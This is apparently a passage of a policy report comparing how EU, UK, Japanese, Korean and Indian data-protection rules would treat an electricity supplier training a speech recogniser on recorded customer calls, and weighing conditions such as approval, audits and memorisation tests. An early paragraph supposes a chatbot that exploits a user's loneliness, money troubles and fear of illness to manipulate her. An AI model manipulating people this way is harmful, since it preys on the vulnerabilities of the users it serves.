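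Since 2 December 2026, the EU has explicitly banned marketing AI systems meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such content and lack adequate safeguards. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, along with training a model to refuse and filtering its output. It also says that the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The rule is far more direct than anything in the GDPR, but it applies only once a company puts a system on the market or into service.

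Data protection may restrain a general-purpose model most by limiting its ability to manipulate people, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged. A chatbot that has read ten years of a user's messages could work out that she is lonely, short of money and afraid of illness, whereas one with no information about her can offer only arguments that work on people in general. Purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data restrict who may assemble such a record and connect it to a model. These duties apply whenever someone uses the system, so an exemption confined to training would not remove them. However, the AI clause that the EU's governments want to add to the GDPR also covers the operation of AI, and companies would cite it to defend such personalised systems.

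## One training project under each regime, and the conditions each attaches

Suppose an electricity supplier holds 200,000 recorded customer calls. It told callers that it records calls to settle disputes and train staff. It now wants to use the recordings to improve its speech recogniser, which turns calls into text but often mishears elderly callers and people with strong accents. Somebody mentions an illness in about 4,000 of the calls. One customer cannot pay her bill during cancer treatment, and another has a husband who depends on a breathing machine. The European, British, Japanese, Korean and Indian rules would each treat this project differently.

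### The same calls under six sets of rules

Under the present GDPR, the supplier can rely on legitimate interest to train on the ordinary calls. It must weigh that interest against the callers' interests, check that training is compatible with the reasons it gave for recording, and tell callers before training starts. The calls about illness are harder to use lawfully. Nobody has made them public, and the Cologne court's theory that the ban on sensitive data applies only after a complaint offers little protection to a company that knows roughly what its recordings contain. The supplier would have to remove those calls or get explicit consent, which is feasible because it has its customers' addresses.

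A familiar objection to removing sensitive data, which EAIF (2026), an alliance of European AI associations, also makes, is that searching for the data is itself a way of processing it. Speech adds a further problem, because the supplier must transcribe the calls before it can search them. Its speech recogniser will make the most mistakes on the callers the supplier most wants in the training set.

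The Council's text would settle the legal basis for training but still require a weighing of interests. According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis concerns only the legal basis, so the supplier would still have to check that training is compatible with the data's original purpose. The larger change concerns the calls about illness. If the search finds 90% of them, 400 remain in the training set. Today those 400 might bring the whole set under the ban, but the new exception would cover them as residual data until the supplier discovers them.

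A British supplier could call the project research if its engineers tested a new way to recognise speech affected by illness and published the results. The new use of the data would then count as compatible with the original purpose. To use the 4,000 calls, the supplier would also have to show a public interest, and better service for people who are hard to understand might qualify. It could hardly claim that notifying its own customers takes disproportionate effort.

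Japan's exemption does little for a supplier that trains its own model, because it covers only sensitive data that is already public and data that one organisation gives to another. The supplier needs consent if its announced purposes do not include training. The exemption helps if the supplier passes the recordings to a speech technology firm. A recogniser learns how sounds correspond to words in general, so it should count as statistics once the detailed rules are in place.

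The position in South Korea is nearly the reverse. The amendment covers the supplier's own reuse of calls it lawfully recorded, but may not cover transferring them to a speech firm. The supplier would have to convince the PIPC that calls with distorted voices and deleted names would not teach the model enough about accents. It would also have to show a public or social benefit, and could point to better access for elderly customers.

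Under Indian law, the supplier would normally need each caller's consent, because the calls are private and the exclusion for public data does not apply. It could instead claim the research exemption. The Act has no special category for health data, so the 4,000 calls would raise no extra legal issue on either route.

| Rules | Who decides | When | What becomes known | What callers can do | What can be undone |
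|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | The supplier, subject to the regulator | Before training; the regulator usually later | A notice to callers | Object with grounds, ask for access or erasure | The regulator can order deletion of the calls and, if proportionate, the model |
| GDPR with the Council's text | The same | The same | The same | The same | The same, but health data the supplier cannot erase may stay if it never reaches outputs or third parties |
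| UK research route | The supplier, subject to the regulator and courts | Before training; outsiders usually later | A notice to callers | The same rights, unless they would seriously impair the research | As under the GDPR |
| Japan (by July 2028) | The supplier and the speech firm | Before training | A public notice naming both firms and describing the model | Little, unless the firms break the Act or the caller is under 16 | The regulator can order a stop and claim what the firms were paid |
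| South Korea (from March 2027) | The regulator | Before training | After the decision, the applicant's name, the main points and a summary of any risk assessment | Ask for access, erasure or an end to the use | The regulator must halt the use of the calls on any of five grounds; the model's fate is unclear |
| India with consent (from May 2027) | Each caller | Before training | A notice to each caller | Refuse, or withdraw consent later | The supplier must erase the calls of those who withdraw; the model's fate is unclear |
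| India as research (from May 2027) | The supplier | Before training; the regulator only after a complaint or referral | Nothing | Nothing under the Act | The supplier can lose the exemption and pay a fine |

The same Indian statute produces both the strictest and the loosest results in the table, depending on which route the supplier chooses. Otherwise, the rules agree more than their wording suggests. Only India's consent route requires callers to agree to the training. None of the regimes requires the supplier to test what the finished model can do, and all of them make it easier to stop the use of the recordings than to withdraw the model.

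The regimes differ mainly in who finds out about the project, and when. Korea's regulator has full details before training, but it can waive the duty to notify callers, so they may not be told. In Japan, customers can find a notice if they look for it in time, though few will. European callers are notified individually and can object, but no outsider has checked whether the project should go ahead.

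### Conditions that apply before training

**Prior approval** exists only in South Korea. It addresses the failure in the I-MED case, where for years no outsider checked the company's judgment. The idea has cross-party support in Korea, where a Democratic Party member and a People Power Party member each led one of the two bills that became the amendment (Shin & Kim, 2026).

The supplier would lose about a month, and the regulator would carry a larger burden. If 500 companies applied in a year and each application took one official ten working days, the PIPC would need about 23 full-time staff just for this. But through approval a regulator can learn what a company is building as well as how it treats data. The same calls could train a program that imitates voices, which would be far more useful to fraudsters than a recogniser, and an honest applicant would have to state that purpose in advance.

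**Notice to the regulator** is much less of a burden, because the company need not wait for an answer. None of the six sets of rules requires it as a separate step. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required it for processing in general, but legislators dropped the duty because, according to the GDPR's preamble, it was a burden and did not always improve protection. A duty confined to AI training would produce fewer notices, though somebody would still have to read them. It could have alerted the Garante to ChatGPT before the bug drew its attention. If the notice gave the data sources, the computing power and the abilities the developer expects, it would also help people who worry about dangerous models. The AI Act requires something similar, but only above its computing threshold.

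A published impact assessment would let outsiders check the supplier's reasoning. Only Korea publishes any part of one, and that is a summary released after the decision. Japanese notices don't have to cover risk.

Publishing an assessment can reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could use. People also write less frankly for publication, so a public assessment may be less useful than a private one. A full version for the regulator and a public summary, released before training, would avoid most of these problems. Under Ayush Sahay's proposal for India, developers would disclose only the categories of data they use. An assessment reveals a risky model only if its template covers the model's abilities, and privacy templates mostly cover people's data.

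**An objection period before training** would let people object while it can still make a practical difference. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training. No regime here sets a minimum period. Letting people object without giving reasons, as the European Commission proposed, matters as much as giving them time.

The loss of data would be small. If 5% of callers objected and the relationship that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text also held for speech, the part of the model's error that depends on the amount of data would grow by about 1.4%. The loss would be more serious if elderly or ill callers objected most often, because the recogniser would then keep making errors on their speech. The period protects only privacy, and it does nothing for the husband with the breathing machine, who never made a call and would not get a notice.

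### Conditions on the data and the finished model

**A secure environment** limits who can copy the recordings and where they can go. South Korea requires safeguards of this kind. The NHS used a stricter version for Foresight, in which the model could not leave either. Confining the model matters more for dangerous models, because an authority can still withdraw a model that exists in one place. But it also rules out releasing the model for download and would stop the supplier licensing its recogniser to other companies, which seems excessive for a recogniser. A reasonable compromise is to confine the recordings and let the model out once it has been tested. A small company could rent the environment from a cloud provider or a public body.

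**Bans on reuse and onward sharing** are clearest in Japan, where the speech firm could not sell the calls to a debt collector or use them to profile customers. These bans address the gradual widening of purposes that led to Foresight. They also keep the data from some people with good reasons to want it, such as researchers who want to check the firm's results. A ban on sharing data does little about dangerous models because the model itself can still be shared.

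Of these conditions, **testing for memorisation before release** seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. None of the six regimes requires it, although the EDPB expects it from developers who claim their model is anonymous.

To test whether a speech recogniser has memorised customers' names, the supplier could have actors record calls from 100 invented customers with unusual names and account numbers, and add these to the real calls before training. After training, its engineers would cover the names in the invented calls with noise and check whether the model fills in the right names. They would also play it silence and check what text it produces. If the model supplies the invented names more often than a version trained without those recordings, it has probably memorised real names too.

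This might take an engineer a week or two, and it should be done before the supplier releases copies it cannot recall. A clean result does not show whether dangerous skills are present.

**Independent audits** address the weakness of letting companies check their own compliance, as they did in the I-MED case. The Japanese government ruled out third-party audits for its exemption, while the PIPC will check approved companies itself. European regulators may audit a company but have no duty to audit AI training regularly.

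A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. If the regulator picked one project in twenty at random and chose the auditor, most companies would pay nothing in a given year, but none could be sure of avoiding an audit. An auditor with access to the model could also notice that a recogniser had become a voice generator, but this would help only if the terms of the audit allowed the auditor to tell an authority responsible for such risks.

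### Undoing a mistake, and ending a permission

**Deletion or retraining**, which European regulators can order and the FTC has obtained in settlements, is the only condition on this list that takes away a model's abilities. Companies resist it because of the cost, and legislators have responded to their objections. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the May draft of the Omnibus would not have required developers to erase leftover sensitive data where that meant re-engineering the model.

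The supplier could limit what it would lose under a deletion order by keeping the version of the recogniser it had before it used the calls. If a regulator later found the training unlawful, the supplier could go back to that version and lose only the improvement, or train again without the disputed calls. A duty to keep the earlier version requires little more than storage, and it weakens the argument that a deletion order would be disproportionate. It helps less with a large model that a developer trained from scratch on mixed data, since there is no earlier version worth returning to. That developer can still keep copies from several stages of training, with a record of which data it had used by then.

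An expiry date with a review would stop a permission from lasting longer than the reasons for it. South Korea's trial scheme has end dates, but its new exemption seems to have none. Japan's review every three years covers the law, not individual companies' projects.

The permission to use the recordings should expire, but not the permission to use the recogniser, since it would be hard to justify switching off one that works well and breaks no rule. Companies would have to plan for the possibility that renewal is refused, and regulators would have to repeat their work. But the regulator could review a project again after the company had learned what the model does. Expiry is therefore one of the few conditions that could reveal whether a model's abilities or uses had changed since the first decision.

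### Do heavy conditions favour large firms?

The arithmetic supports this objection. If an application for approval, a memorisation test and an audit together cost €60,000, they would add 20% to the electricity supplier's project, which might cost €300,000, but only 0.06% to a general-purpose model costing €100 million. The large developer also has staff lawyers who have made such applications before.

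Governments and industry made related complaints about the Omnibus. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote in June that it was difficult to see "any real simplification" for AI. It attributed this to the added conditions on sensitive data and the removal of Article 88c, which the governments later restored in another form. Truth on the Market had recommended adopting both of the Commission's AI provisions. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the article on legitimate interest as a gain because uncertainty had held back European developers.

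The campaigners reply that exemptions also favour large firms. noyb argues that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones. EDRi adds that complicated classifications, under which the same data is personal for one holder but not for another, suit companies that can afford legal and technical advice.

Both sides have a point, since fixed costs weigh on small companies and a loose rule most helps whoever already holds the data. An exemption without conditions would save the supplier €60,000 and let Meta use two decades of posts with less risk of a challenge. It is not obvious that this would leave small companies better placed.

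Some conditions also burden small companies less than others. A public notice or a saved copy of an old model costs almost nothing, and published assessments and Korea's fast track spare newcomers some of the work. Approval and audit are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for projects that could do serious harm.

CERRE instead proposes rules that distinguish cases where developers and the people in the data want the same thing from cases where their interests conflict. It lists linguistic diversity as a case of shared interests. The supplier's project fits well, since callers with strong accents would benefit from a recogniser that understood them. But a company describes its own purpose, and the supplier could later use the same recogniser to flag customers who sound ill or short of money. Lighter treatment would therefore have to come with a ban on other uses of both the recordings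 and the model.

Exempting small companies would be simpler, but it would also exempt some of the riskiest projects. Annalise.ai was a new joint venture when it received close to 30 million patient studies. A threshold based on the number of people in the data, how sensitive the data is and whether the developer will publish the model would have covered that project. Under the same threshold, the electricity supplier could avoid both approval and audit by removing the calls about illness. It would then pay only for a notice, an objection period and a memorisation test.
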